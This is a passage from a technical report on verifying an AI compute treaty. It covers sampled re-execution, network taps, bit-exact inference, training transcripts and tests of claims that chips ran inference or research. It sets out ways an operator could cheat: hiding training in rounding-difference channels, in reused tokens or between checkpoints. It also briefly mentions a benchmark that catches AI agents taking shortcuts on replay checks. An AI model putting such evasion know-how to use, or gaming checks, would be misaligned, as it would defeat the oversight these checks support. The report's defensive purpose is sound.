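5. These computers check the data against the hashes, run the work again, compare the results and test whether the rules allowed it.
6. They release a minimal verdict to both sides.

Neither side has to trust the other's computers, because the operator, the verifier and a third party each supply their own, and no data leaves until their outputs match. AI chips are too complex for anyone to guarantee they are secure, so a simpler device sends them the inputs but not the recorded output. This prevents a compromised chip from passing by copying the operator's claimed result.

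An operator that can't produce the data, or whose data doesn't match the hash, fails the check outright. A different result from the re-run is harder to interpret, because either a lie about the job or a technical fault could cause it. If the computers give conflicting results, they release no verdict and both sides have to investigate.

### How many samples the verifier needs

The probability of catching at least one false record is

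P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of records that are false and n is the number checked. If 1% are false, each random pick has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance of missing them 300 times in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 samples catch at least one with a probability of about 95%. A site with a billion records needs no more checks than one with a million.

| Samples checked | Chance of catching 1% false records | Chance of catching 0.1% false records |
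|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

At the invented site, the operator could take its declared run over the limit by lying about 3.3% of the chip-hours. About 90 samples would catch that with 95% probability, but only if the verifier samples randomly from the chip-hours rather than from the lines in the log. A long training job might take up one line in a log that also lists a million short customer requests, and 300 randomly chosen lines would have only a 0.03% chance of including it.

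The formula also holds only if checking a false record always exposes it. If the check works only half the time and 1% of records are false, 300 samples have a 78% chance of exposing at least one. Equipment errors can also make honest records fail the check. If they spoil one honest record in 1,000, 300 checks of honest records will produce at least one failure about 26% of the time. A single mismatch can't prove cheating, so it calls for investigation, and an operator that wants to stay undetected can't risk many investigations.

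Sampling can't find work that has no record, so the verifier still needs to count chip-hours. An operator could fill a gap in that count with invented customer requests, but those would also have to pass a re-run, so the operator would need to do the computation for them somewhere.

### A design for tapping a whole data center

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would capture the traffic between a data center and the outside world. The device would sit on every link, overwrite the parts of each packet header that could carry a hidden message, and hash the contents.

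They haven't built it, but they ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 Mbit/s. They estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs could send out about 320 Gbit/s, roughly 8,000 times as much. They expect existing hardware to close that gap, since stock exchanges and financial regulators already use taps that work at up to 400 Gbit/s.

They also estimate that, in the worst case, a year of hashes from such a site would fill 200 petabytes, and the operator would have to keep another 1,260 petabytes of original data on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They put this cost at less than 1% of the cost of the data center and think more efficient storage could reduce it enormously. They also found that if the device hashed each word fragment separately, the verifier could breach privacy by hashing all 200,000 or so possible fragments and looking for matches. Hashing at least ten together would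 prevent this.

A tap at the edge of the site makes it harder to get the results of secret work out, but the invented operator could still train a model and leave the weights in the building. Cankaya's overview therefore suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred chips when they run inference. The 650 chips that could push the declared run over the limit would span at least two groups of 400, so they would have to exchange data through a tap unless each group trained separately. For declared training, the boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the verifier would need taps on the much faster links inside it.

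Even the results might leak out. The checks available when Cankaya and colleagues wrote their paper tolerated small differences between the original output and the re-run, and an operator could hide information in those differences. They estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs all running inference, that comes to 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the invented site, with half of its 20,000 chips on inference, sending the same model would take about 46 days. These figures assume that the operator controls every output.

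### Why identical work gives different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

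GPUs divide long sums among many small processors, and the way they are divided depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports this effect in software that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Changing the batch size shifted values by about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit, although repeated runs under the same conditions were identical. In one 8-bit format, values moved by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch. In a language model, a tiny shift can occasionally change the next word, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

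Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the verifier doesn't have to tolerate these differences if the operator records five things:

- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

With these fixed, repeated runs of unmodified inference software matched to the last bit, except for some models with compressed integer weights, because one routine added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Moving between two versions of Nvidia's software changed some intermediate values by 1–5%, so the operator would have to keep old versions available.

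The verifier may not need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates a GPU's rounding, and tested it mostly on separate parts of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. For one of the two main kinds of layer, the program reproduced every intermediate value from four types of Nvidia GPU. For the other, it matched all 71 million values compared in a test with 4,000 tokens.

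Exact matching can also provide evidence of unreported work. If the operator ran extra requests alongside the ones it reported, the larger batch could change the last digits of the recorded results. However, this check doesn't work with some newer software, which gives the same digits at any batch size.

Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 typical requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors, and probably at least ten times that if the program has to imitate the rounding. If 0.1% of the records were false, a sample of that size would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. In a pessimistic case, with ten times as many requests and much longer texts, the estimate rises to about 275 processors, before allowing for the extra work of imitating the rounding.

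### Training transcripts

The verifier checks a training run using a training transcript, because the run doesn't divide into short prompts and answers. The transcript contains the starting weights, the code, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints saved along the way. The operator commits to these by hash as the run proceeds. To test the transcript, the verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the next stretch of recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The data order matters because each weight update depends on the earlier ones.

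If the invented operator had divided its declared run into 1,000 equal segments, each would have taken about 5,600 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 100 H100s could re-run one in a little over two days, and re-running 14 would take 1.4% of the whole run's compute. These re-runs would help confirm the declared FLOP total, which power readings can't confirm precisely. But if the operator had hidden the missing 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training between one pair of checkpoints, 14 random checks would have a 1.4% chance of finding it. That segment would have used about 250 times as much compute as each of the others, so the verifier should also compare how long the segments took and how far the weights moved in each.

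*RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can speed up training and inference systems, shows that partial replay can work in practice. Each check starts from fixed weights, uses inputs identified by hash, and rejects runs with missing, repeated or reordered steps. One test replays 64 weight updates. The benchmark also includes deliberately faulty runs, one that never updated the weights and one with the wrong learning rate (which sets the size of each update). These checks cover a few fixed workloads and are meant to catch shortcuts by an agent, which is much easier than catching a state that has prepared a false transcript.

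Exact matching is also less certain for training. Cankaya tested only inference, and some common training routines add numbers in an unpredictable order, so their results can vary. Developers can use alternatives that always give the same result, and Cankaya says these are already the preferred choice for training leading models. Where a run didn't use them, the verifier would have to accept approximate matches. According to Baker and colleagues, it is an open problem how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run even though the record is false.

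### What exists so far

| Part of the system | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps and fast hashing | Built for other uses | Not proven against a hostile state at an AI site |
| Filters that remove hidden messages from traffic | Research prototype | Earlier versions assumed that one side could trust the device |
| Gateway combining taps, filters and hashing | Designed, with a small simulation | No hardware |
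| Exact re-runs of inference | Prototype | Emulator tested on one small model and Nvidia GPUs |
| Partial re-runs of training | Working in a benchmark | Not tested against false transcripts |
| Sealed-off computers that both sides accept | Designed | Simpler versions exist for nuclear inspections |

The nuclear systems analyze radiation from a warhead and show inspectors only a yes-or-no result. Re-running an AI model is far more complicated, and the computers doing it would hold the operator's weights and customer data, so even a small leak could be serious.

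Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace those computers. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, and the verifier can check it without seeing the private data. According to Cankaya's overview, one system needed 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is very slow, but three such GPUs could produce over 300 proofs a day. A model 100 times larger would need about 30 GPUs if proving time grew at the rate seen in those tests. These proofs use whole numbers, so they don't yet reproduce a GPU's exact rounding.

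Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says researchers are now developing pilots. Amodo is building verification tools and wants governments and companies to decide which claims matter most. Its examples of claims to prove include that chips run only inference and that training uses the agreed code and data.

### Totals or individual jobs

Researchers disagree about whether verifiers need evidence this detailed. Cankaya expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or a site's split between training and inference, won't be enough to stop covert cheating. An agreement might also limit which models run and how people use them, and these figures reveal little about either. The overview therefore calls for evidence that can identify every forward pass, although Cankaya asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

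Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could measure the split to within about 6%. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers can check now or soon. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown doesn't require new verification technology. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and compute telemetry.

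These positions partly reflect different assumptions about the operator. Cankaya plans for a government that colludes with all its companies to cheat and won't let a rival see their secrets. The AI Frontiers proposal requires governments to accept that exposure. Its inspectors would also use the companies' existing monitoring systems, which a determined cheater might manipulate, but they could question staff and investigate anything odd. The positions also depend on which rule is being enforced. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, base their draft treaty's training limits on FLOP totals, but would enforce those limits by verifying how the chips were used.

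The invented treaty limits a total too, so its verifier doesn't need to identify every forward pass, but an audited split isn't enough, because a 6% error could hide enough training to break the limit. Nobody has built the full re-execution system, so inspectors with access to code and logs are currently the best option. If the operator allows it, inspectors could already re-run samples on the operator's chips, starting with the inference row because it has the most room to hide a run. A successful re-run would confirm that a model produced an answer, but it wouldn't rule out that the answer was later used for training.

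## Test the claim that it was inference

The operator says that 21.6 million chip-hours, half the site's total, went to inference. It may have served customers, run a model for its own staff and software agents (to write code, for example), or generated text to train a model on later. Telemetry can't reliably distinguish these uses, and a successful re-run is consistent with all three. But under the counting rule proposed earlier, compute spent on text that later trains a model counts toward that model's total. The operator could therefore be telling the truth about inference and still have broken the treaty.

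### What each use leaves behind

| Evidence | Serving customers | Internal use | Generating training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Many accounts, busier at some hours than others | Internal keys that lead to staff or agents | Large batches, often with many attempts at one prompt |
| Payments | Customer receipts, except from free users | None, or transfers between departments | None, or a sale to a partner company |
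| Tokens | On customers' bills | In internal usage records | In stored datasets, often with grades |
| Model version | Usually a released model | Sometimes an unreleased one | Often a model still in training |
| Outgoing traffic | Answers leave the site within seconds | Answers go to company systems | Answers go to storage or a training cluster |

The model version can be especially useful evidence, because during reinforcement learning the developer keeps updating the model that produces the rollouts. If the weights behind a service supposedly run for customers change many times a day, the operator should explain why.

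*Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a third party could eventually confirm that a specific model version produced a given output. The method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't easily tamper with. Cloud companies already have the hardware, but Google's and Amazon's main services for running AI models don't offer this confirmation to users, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any equivalent. According to *Beyond Training*, companies could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years. The confirmation would still identify only the model, so it wouldn't rule out training, because a developer can train on a released model's answers too.

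### The token balance

Whatever the purpose, this much inference should have processed an enormous number of tokens. The verifier can estimate how many and compare the result with the operator's records:

tokens = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak rate (FLOP/s) × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token, which in many large models are only part of the total. Each active parameter takes about two operations per token in a forward pass. The formula omits the extra computation needed to attend to earlier tokens in very long texts.

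If the chips achieve 15% utilization, the 21.6 million chip-hours provide 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This utilization is lower than the 40% assumed for training because memory speed limits text generation. If the model has 200 billion active parameters, it uses 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the chips could process about 29 trillion tokens over the 90 days, or 3.7 million a second. The total includes both the prompts the model read and the answers it wrote.

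The estimate changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Active parameters | Tokens at 5% utilization | Tokens at 15% | Tokens at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 38 trillion | 115 trillion | 231 trillion |
| 200 billion | 9.6 trillion | 29 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 12 trillion |

The verifier can check the model's size from its weights, and should do a separate calculation for each model the operator served. Utilization is harder to check. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service in early 2025. It used an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed, to handle 608 billion prompt tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens. For 342 billion of the prompt tokens, the system reused stored results from earlier requests. With 37 billion active parameters, processing the other prompt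 tokens and generating the output comes to about 21% of the chips' 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of this work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

At 21% utilization, the invented operator could have processed its 29 trillion tokens in about 15.6 million chip-hours. It could have used the other 6 million chip-hours for 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training at 40% utilization, over four times the amount needed to bring the declared run to the limit. To hide only the missing 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would need to run its service at 16% utilization and tell the verifier it was 15%.

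Reused results could hide more compute. Customers' bills may include tokens that the chips never processed, and in DeepSeek's one-day figures, the total token count was 79% higher than the count of calculated tokens. If the same were true at the invented site, the chips would have processed only 16 trillion of the 29 trillion tokens billed. At 15% utilization, that would leave 9.5 million chip-hours unexplained, which is more than a run at the threshold needs. The verifier must therefore ask for separate counts of calculated and reused tokens.

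Inspectors should also measure efficiency instead of assuming it. They could run the operator's own model on one of its servers, feed it a sample of recorded requests and count the tokens per chip-hour. The measurement error would have to be below 6.5%, because that share of the inference row is 1.4 million chip-hours, which could push the declared run over the limit. A real service will fall short of the measured rate when demand is low, because the operator keeps enough chips ready for its busiest hours. If the shortfall is the same at noon and at 4 a.m., it looks more like another job is using the chips.

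Other records should agree with the token count:

- Calculated and reused tokens in the request log should add up to the tokens on customers' bills plus those from free and internal use.
- Payments should make commercial sense. At the earlier hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $43 million, or about $1.50 per million tokens. If paying customers brought in only $5 million, the operator should be able to show who else used the service.
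- Outgoing traffic should fit the number of answers. If 40% of the tokens were answers, at about four bytes each, roughly 6 MB of text would leave the site every second, before encryption and other overhead. Copying a one-terabyte model out over a day would triple that.

Images and video take up far more space than text, so the verifier needs separate figures for them.

### When the customer is the operator

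Internal inference is a reasonable explanation for a lot of compute, because AI companies use their own models to write code, run evaluations and monitor other models. But it leaves no payments to check and no outside customers to interview. Suppose the operator says that a quarter of the inference row, or 7.2 trillion tokens, was internal. With 2,000 employees, that would average 40 million tokens per person per day, far too many for someone typing questions but possible for someone running dozens of agents. Those agents should have left finished code, test reports or further jobs, and inspectors can ask to see a random sample.

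The quarter would also amount to 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 15% utilization. If those tokens were rollouts for the declared run, they would put that run over the limit.

Proving that the chips ran only inference wouldn't satisfy every proposed rule on internal use. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. An operator would then have to prove which model its staff used, which Amodo lists as a separate claim to verify. Internal inference also wouldn't count toward the minimum share for customers that the AI Futures Project proposes.

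The invented treaty allows internal inference with any model, so the verifier mainly needs to know whether anyone trained on the outputs. The verifier should still ask for model versions, because an unreleased model that isn't in the operator's declarations must have come from a training run.

### Where the outputs went

The output-destination test starts with a random sample of answers from the operator's committed log. The operator has to show where each one went, such as to a customer's connection, an employee's screen or a storage system. If a network tap recorded the traffic leaving the site, the verifier can check that a supposed customer answer left at the stated time. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping the connections between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's upfront cost. Traffic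 inside the building, where an answer would travel if the operator were saving it for training, is harder to tap.

Cankaya and colleagues reason that if the operator can match all its recorded traffic to declared work, the verifier can be satisfied that the cluster did no undeclared computation. They leave open how to decide whether the declared work follows the rules. An answer sent to a real customer passes the matching test even if the operator also kept a copy.

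The verifier therefore also needs to work backward from the data used in the declared run and every later one. Under supervision, the operator could search that data for the hashes of earlier answers without showing anyone the text. This would find exact copies but miss paraphrases, so inspectors would also need to see where each dataset came from and which programs had edited it.

Measuring storage won't help much. Generating 5 trillion tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to bring the declared run to the limit. Stored as text, those tokens would take up about 20 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives, and the operator might keep only the best tenth.

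Outputs from genuine inference can also become training data later. An operator might answer a customer's question in March and decide in June to train on the conversation. Unless the treaty bans training on customer data, as the AI Futures Project proposes, the verifier can accept only that nobody has trained on the outputs so far. It should keep a register of stored outputs and add the compute used to generate them to the training total of any model later trained on them.

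### Limiting what comes in

Another approach is to make the inference part of the site unable to support a large training run. If the verifier has approved the inference code and the model's weights in advance, the prompt is the only new data a computer needs to reproduce an answer. At two bytes per token, even a million-token prompt is 2 MB.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, builds on this difference. It argues that inference is naturally "compartmentalized" and that frontier training (training the most advanced models) can't be. It proposes protocols for proving that a data center's work is compartmentalized without revealing confidential information.

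The earlier formula of six operations per parameter per token implies that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 200 billion active parameters would train on about 8.3 trillion tokens. To reproduce the final weights from approved ones, a computer would need all that data, about 17 terabytes, which is eight million times the 2 MB needed for the longest prompt. It would also need 25 million times as much computation as reading that prompt.

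An operator could try to divide the run into small steps, so that each used no more data than a prompt. But each step starts from the weights that the previous one changed. Those weights aren't on the approved list, so the operator would have to count them as incoming data. For a model with a trillion total parameters, the weights and the running values used to update them could easily take 10 terabytes, five million times the allowance. Even the missing 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the invented site would need over a million times the allowance if the operator treated it as one job.

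To check a claim of inference, the verifier could have the operator divide all its traffic into input-output pairs. The verifier would then pick pairs at random, and the operator would have to reproduce each pair's output using only its input and the approved weights, within a compute limit. The paper argues that a data center couldn't pass its protocols during a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to pass them.

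This rules out large training runs but not all training. Someone could still make a small adjustment to a model with a few megabytes of data. Rollouts would also pass, because each one is an ordinary prompt and answer, and the operator could send them to another site to train on. The operator would also need approval for the new weights whenever it replaced a model, so the verifier would have to check how each new version was trained.

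A simpler version restricts how fast data can move. The operator would divide its inference chips into groups and limit the traffic between each group and everything else. Four hundred of the invented site's chips would handle about 150,000 tokens a second, or 0.6 MB of text. A limit of 10 MB/s would leave plenty of room for that, but sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours. In ordinary training, chips need to exchange an update every few seconds. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference.

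The weakness is again training that communicates very little. If an operator could compress the update 500-fold, as researchers have done with small models, sending it would take a little over three minutes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes to erase new checkpoints before anyone can copy them. It also suggests recomputing outputs to reduce hidden channels below 0.01%, so that developers couldn't smuggle out rollouts. Its guess is that working around such measures would take at least a year, if it's possible at all, unless AI does much of the research.

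Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* makes the more modest claim that its design would let a verifier conclude either that no frontier training was taking place or that the restrictions made it too expensive to train a new model ten times the size of today's largest. The invented treaty's limit is well below that, so its verifier would need tighter restrictions. These could hinder honest customers, since a service that generates or analyzes video may need much more traffic than one that handles text.

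### Whether to verify only inference

Some researchers would base an agreement on tests like these. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as verifying that monitored compute only runs inference from permitted models. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

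The best argument for starting with inference is that it would allow a pause in training without shutting down services people already use. David (in Somerville) says verification tools would let data centers turn back on under such a pause. Companies could keep earning money from their chips, and the verifier wouldn't have to judge what an experiment was for or which run a checkpoint belonged to, because any large training run at a monitored site would be a violation.

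Verifying inference is also probably easier than verifying training, which Lui calls "arguably more technically demanding". A reader replying to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* points out that exact re-runs require every piece of software to behave identically each time. The reader accepts that someone has demonstrated this for one model's inference, but calls extending it to every training run a "re-engineering nightmare". Cankaya is more optimistic about training, but the inference-only approach doesn't depend on who is right.

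Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the necessary technology would take one to two years to get ready. Amodo is already building a pilot that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing has a government-funded team attacking verification equipment on H100 servers and publishing the results, including failures.

Companies could still improve their models under an inference-only agreement. They could stockpile data, as mentioned earlier, and the AI Futures Project warns that staff would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, even if companies had to spend all their compute on external inference. Astral Codex Ten says the plan would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could audit. Anyone training on the remaining chips would still benefit from rollouts produced at the audited sites.

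In December 2026, Lui cautioned the field against relying entirely or mostly on inference-only verification, technically or politically. She doesn't think the approach is useless or that people should stop working on it, and she isn't calling for everyone to switch to training verification.

That seems right, if only because an agreement may not ban all training. The invented treaty permits training runs below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the operator has declared one at the same site. Inference-only checks could cover the 10,000 chips in the inference row if the operator separated them from the rest, which would remove the largest hiding place. But these checks couldn't confirm that the declared run stayed under the limit or show what happened in the research row. Governments that funded only inference verification could enforce a pause but would struggle to let even limited training resume.

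## Test the claim that it was research or scientific computing

The operator says that 15% of the site's chip-hours went to research and 5% to scientific computing. Research is harder to check than inference because experiments legitimately change weights, so finding that a chip was training doesn't contradict the claim. The 15% share isn't suspicious either, because developers often use much more compute working out how to train a model than training the version they release.

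### How much compute goes to development

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. It started from press reports that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. The reports drew on documents that investors received in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

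Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of the company's R&D compute spending. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%, though with wide margins of error. Besides small experiments, the rest includes generating synthetic data and training models that were never released, both of which can count as training under the rule proposed earlier. An operator could therefore follow normal accounting practice in calling such work research and still have broken the treaty.

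Those figures measure spending, whereas *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts GPU-hours for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. Development, which includes failed runs and experiments with data and training settings, took 4.6 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (million GPU-hours) | Development (million GPU-hours) | Development share |
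|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.28 | 2.79 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 0.06 | 2.42 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples and preferences | 0.02 | 0.34 | 93.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.12 | 1.30 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1.49 | 6.85 | 82.2% |

Morrison and colleagues attribute the high share to the number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) put the impact of developing an earlier set of models at about half that of training them, although Morrison and colleagues restate this as half of all compute.

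Published figures for a single model often leave this work out. DeepSeek (2024) reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. It said its costs excluded earlier research and ablation experiments, which test a design by changing or removing one part at a time. If the ratio of development compute to final-run compute was the same as for Olmo 3, development would have taken another 12.9 million GPU-hours. The true number could be very different, but the published figure would be lower than the total use of DeepSeek's chips even if the company had been honest.

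The invented operator's claim is modest by these standards. Research makes up 54% of the chip-hours it attributes to research and the declared run combined. Counting the abandoned run as development too would raise the share to 66%, still below the 77–90% that Denain and Wu's figures imply. Some of the development may have happened in earlier quarters.

### What the research total could contain

A believable chip-hour total is weak evidence of what the chips ran. Assuming 40% utilization, each of the possibilities below would use nearly all of the operator's 6.5 million research chip-hours.

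| Possible contents | Size of the jobs | Result under the invented treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 920 separate experiments of 10²² FLOP | 64 chips for 4.6 days each | Allowed |
| 9 separate runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | 512 chips for 57 days each | Allowed |
| One run of 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3,000 chips for 90 days | Allowed, but over the limit if utilization was 44% |
| 720 experiments of 10²² FLOP, plus 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training on the declared model | 650 chips for 90 days for the further training | At the limit |

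To tell these apart, the verifier needs to see the individual jobs, how they were connected and what the operator learned from them.

### The job-size test

The verifier should ask for a list of every research job, sorted by chip-hours. The number of jobs is a poor guide to compute use because most jobs are small. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) studied a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s while one project used it to develop language models. Jobs that ran on a single eight-chip server made up 76.9% of all jobs but used 1.8% of GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of jobs and used 73.3% of the time.

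Other clusters show a similar imbalance. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports that most jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer are small, but large jobs use a disproportionate share of resources. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) reports that pretraining jobs of at least 128 GPUs accounted for about half of all language-model training GPU-hours on a training cluster shared by several teams.

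A few very large research jobs are therefore normal. If the invented operator's research followed the SAKURAONE pattern, the largest 3.3% of its jobs would have used about 4.7 million chip-hours, enough for 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator could truthfully say that most of its jobs were tiny even if it had also done a huge run.

At most 92 jobs of 10²³ FLOP fit into the research row, so inspectors could examine every job above that size. They could sample the rest by chip-hours, as they would for re-execution.

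Inspectors can roughly check the list against telemetry. In the SAKURAONE project, jobs on 17–32 servers typically kept their chips busy 98.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% for jobs on one server and 17.7% for jobs on two. (These percentages are not the utilization in the FLOP formula.) If the operator says a group of racks ran small experiments but the chips were almost never idle, inspectors should look more closely. On Perlmutter, though, activity peaked for jobs of 33–512 GPUs and fell for larger ones, so the verifier would need to calibrate this check on known jobs at the same site.

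### Links between jobs and inherited weights

Even an accurate list of jobs can make a project look smaller than it was, because large training runs often stop and restart as new jobs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a 504-GPU cluster where automatic restarts produced 12 chains totaling 73 attempts, about six per chain. The verifier should join the jobs in each chain before sorting the list, and apply the earlier presumption that large jobs belong together unless the operator shows otherwise.

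The proposed record of each job's starting and saved weights is especially useful here because it can distinguish separate experiments from one continued training run, even when job sizes and power readings are identical. Suppose the log contains 100 jobs of 2 × 10²² FLOP. If they all started from the same weights to compare different settings, each new model had 2 × 10²² FLOP more training than the original. If each job instead started from the weights that the previous one saved, the last model had 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP more, enough to take the declared run to the limit.

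The verifier can re-run a sample of jobs to check these records. It should also ask whether the declared run used any data or reward models from the research jobs.

### Experiment plans and results

An experiment should also leave evidence of what the researchers wanted to learn. For each job it selects, the verifier can ask for the plan, the settings that the researchers varied, the results and any decision that followed. These records should be consistent with each other. If 60 jobs supposedly compared mixtures of training data, the mixtures should differ, and the declared run would probably use one of the better ones. Researchers do change their minds, so the verifier should ask about a mismatch before accusing anyone of a false claim.

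Scientists don't always keep records of how long each run took. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reproduces a checklist for machine learning papers, with questions about the compute behind each experiment and whether the project needed more than the paper reports, for example because of failed experiments. The paper's answer gives about 150 GPU-hours for the original cloud runs but notes that no timings for individual runs survive.

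That hardly matters for 150 GPU-hours, but it would for a job of 10²³ FLOP, which takes about 70,000 chip-hours and would cost $140,000 at the earlier hypothetical price. A treaty could let small exploratory jobs run without a plan but require a dated plan before any job of that size starts.

Operators have an honest reason to resist showing their results. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works can copy a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. Inspectors could limit this risk by reading the plans and results on site without taking copies, starting with the largest jobs.

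### Tests of scientific workloads

The scientific computing row covers 2.2 million chip-hours, or about 1,000 chips running for 90 days. Adding about 65% of that to the declared run would bring it to the limit. Simulating molecules or the weather doesn't train a model, so if the claim is true, the whole row can normally be removed from the dispute.

Scientific clusters often have many users. In ten days, 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs to the GPU cluster described in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026). Chemistry and chemical and biological engineering together reserved 61% of the GPU time. An operator with a similar program should have many scientists inspectors can interview. But inspectors can't tell what a job did from the user's department, since chemists also train neural networks. A handful of people could also use 1,000 chips for one large simulation.

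| Evidence | Supports the claim | Needs an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A known simulation program that the verifier can run | A private program, or one built on machine learning software |
| Numerical precision | Suits both the problem and the chips | Heavy double-precision work on chips that do it very slowly |
| Project approval | A dated proposal requesting a similar number of chip-hours | Approval dated after the verifier's question |
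| Output | Physical quantities, such as the positions of atoms over time | Model weights or large collections of text |
| Publications | Papers that describe the work and name the machine | No results several years later |

Code and output are the strongest evidence because inspectors can test them together. Many simulations regularly save their state, so inspectors can re-run the work between two saved states, as they would with training checkpoints. Papers usually appear long after a 90-day period ends, and military or commercial scientists may never publish, so a lack of papers is at first only weak evidence against the claim.

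Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to handle non-AI work in AI data centers. The operator could move it to ordinary processors or other chips not specialized for AI, so that it would no longer account for any use of the AI chips. The operator could also do the task with neural networks, which the verifier could check like any other AI work. Or the verifier could use a re-execution method designed for that type of simulation, or classify the work from its code, its data movements or possibly the design of the cluster. Telemetry might help with classification, though only 65 of Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs were scientific computing.

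For work that isn't sensitive, Baker and colleagues would also allow checks that don't protect confidentiality. These checks are the best place to start at the invented site. A university chemist may be happy to hand over the code, inputs and results, in which case the verifier needs no special equipment. A government that wants to keep weapons simulations secret would do better to run them on other chips.

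### The precision test

The type of arithmetic a chip does well can also make a claim of scientific computing more or less plausible. Double precision, or FP64, stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, while the 16-bit formats common in AI keep two or three. Many simulations use double precision because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks usually tolerate much lower precision.

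Some recent AI chips have very little capacity for double-precision calculations. Nvidia's specifications for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, list 100 trillion double-precision operations per second, or about 1.4 trillion per GPU. The listed 16-bit figure is 3,600 times as high. If that figure includes the doubling Nvidia advertises for sparse calculations, the ratio for ordinary calculations is 1,800. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* shows a 29-fold drop in double-precision speed, from 40 trillion operations per second on the earlier B200 to 1.39 trillion on the B300, the Blackwell Ultra version.

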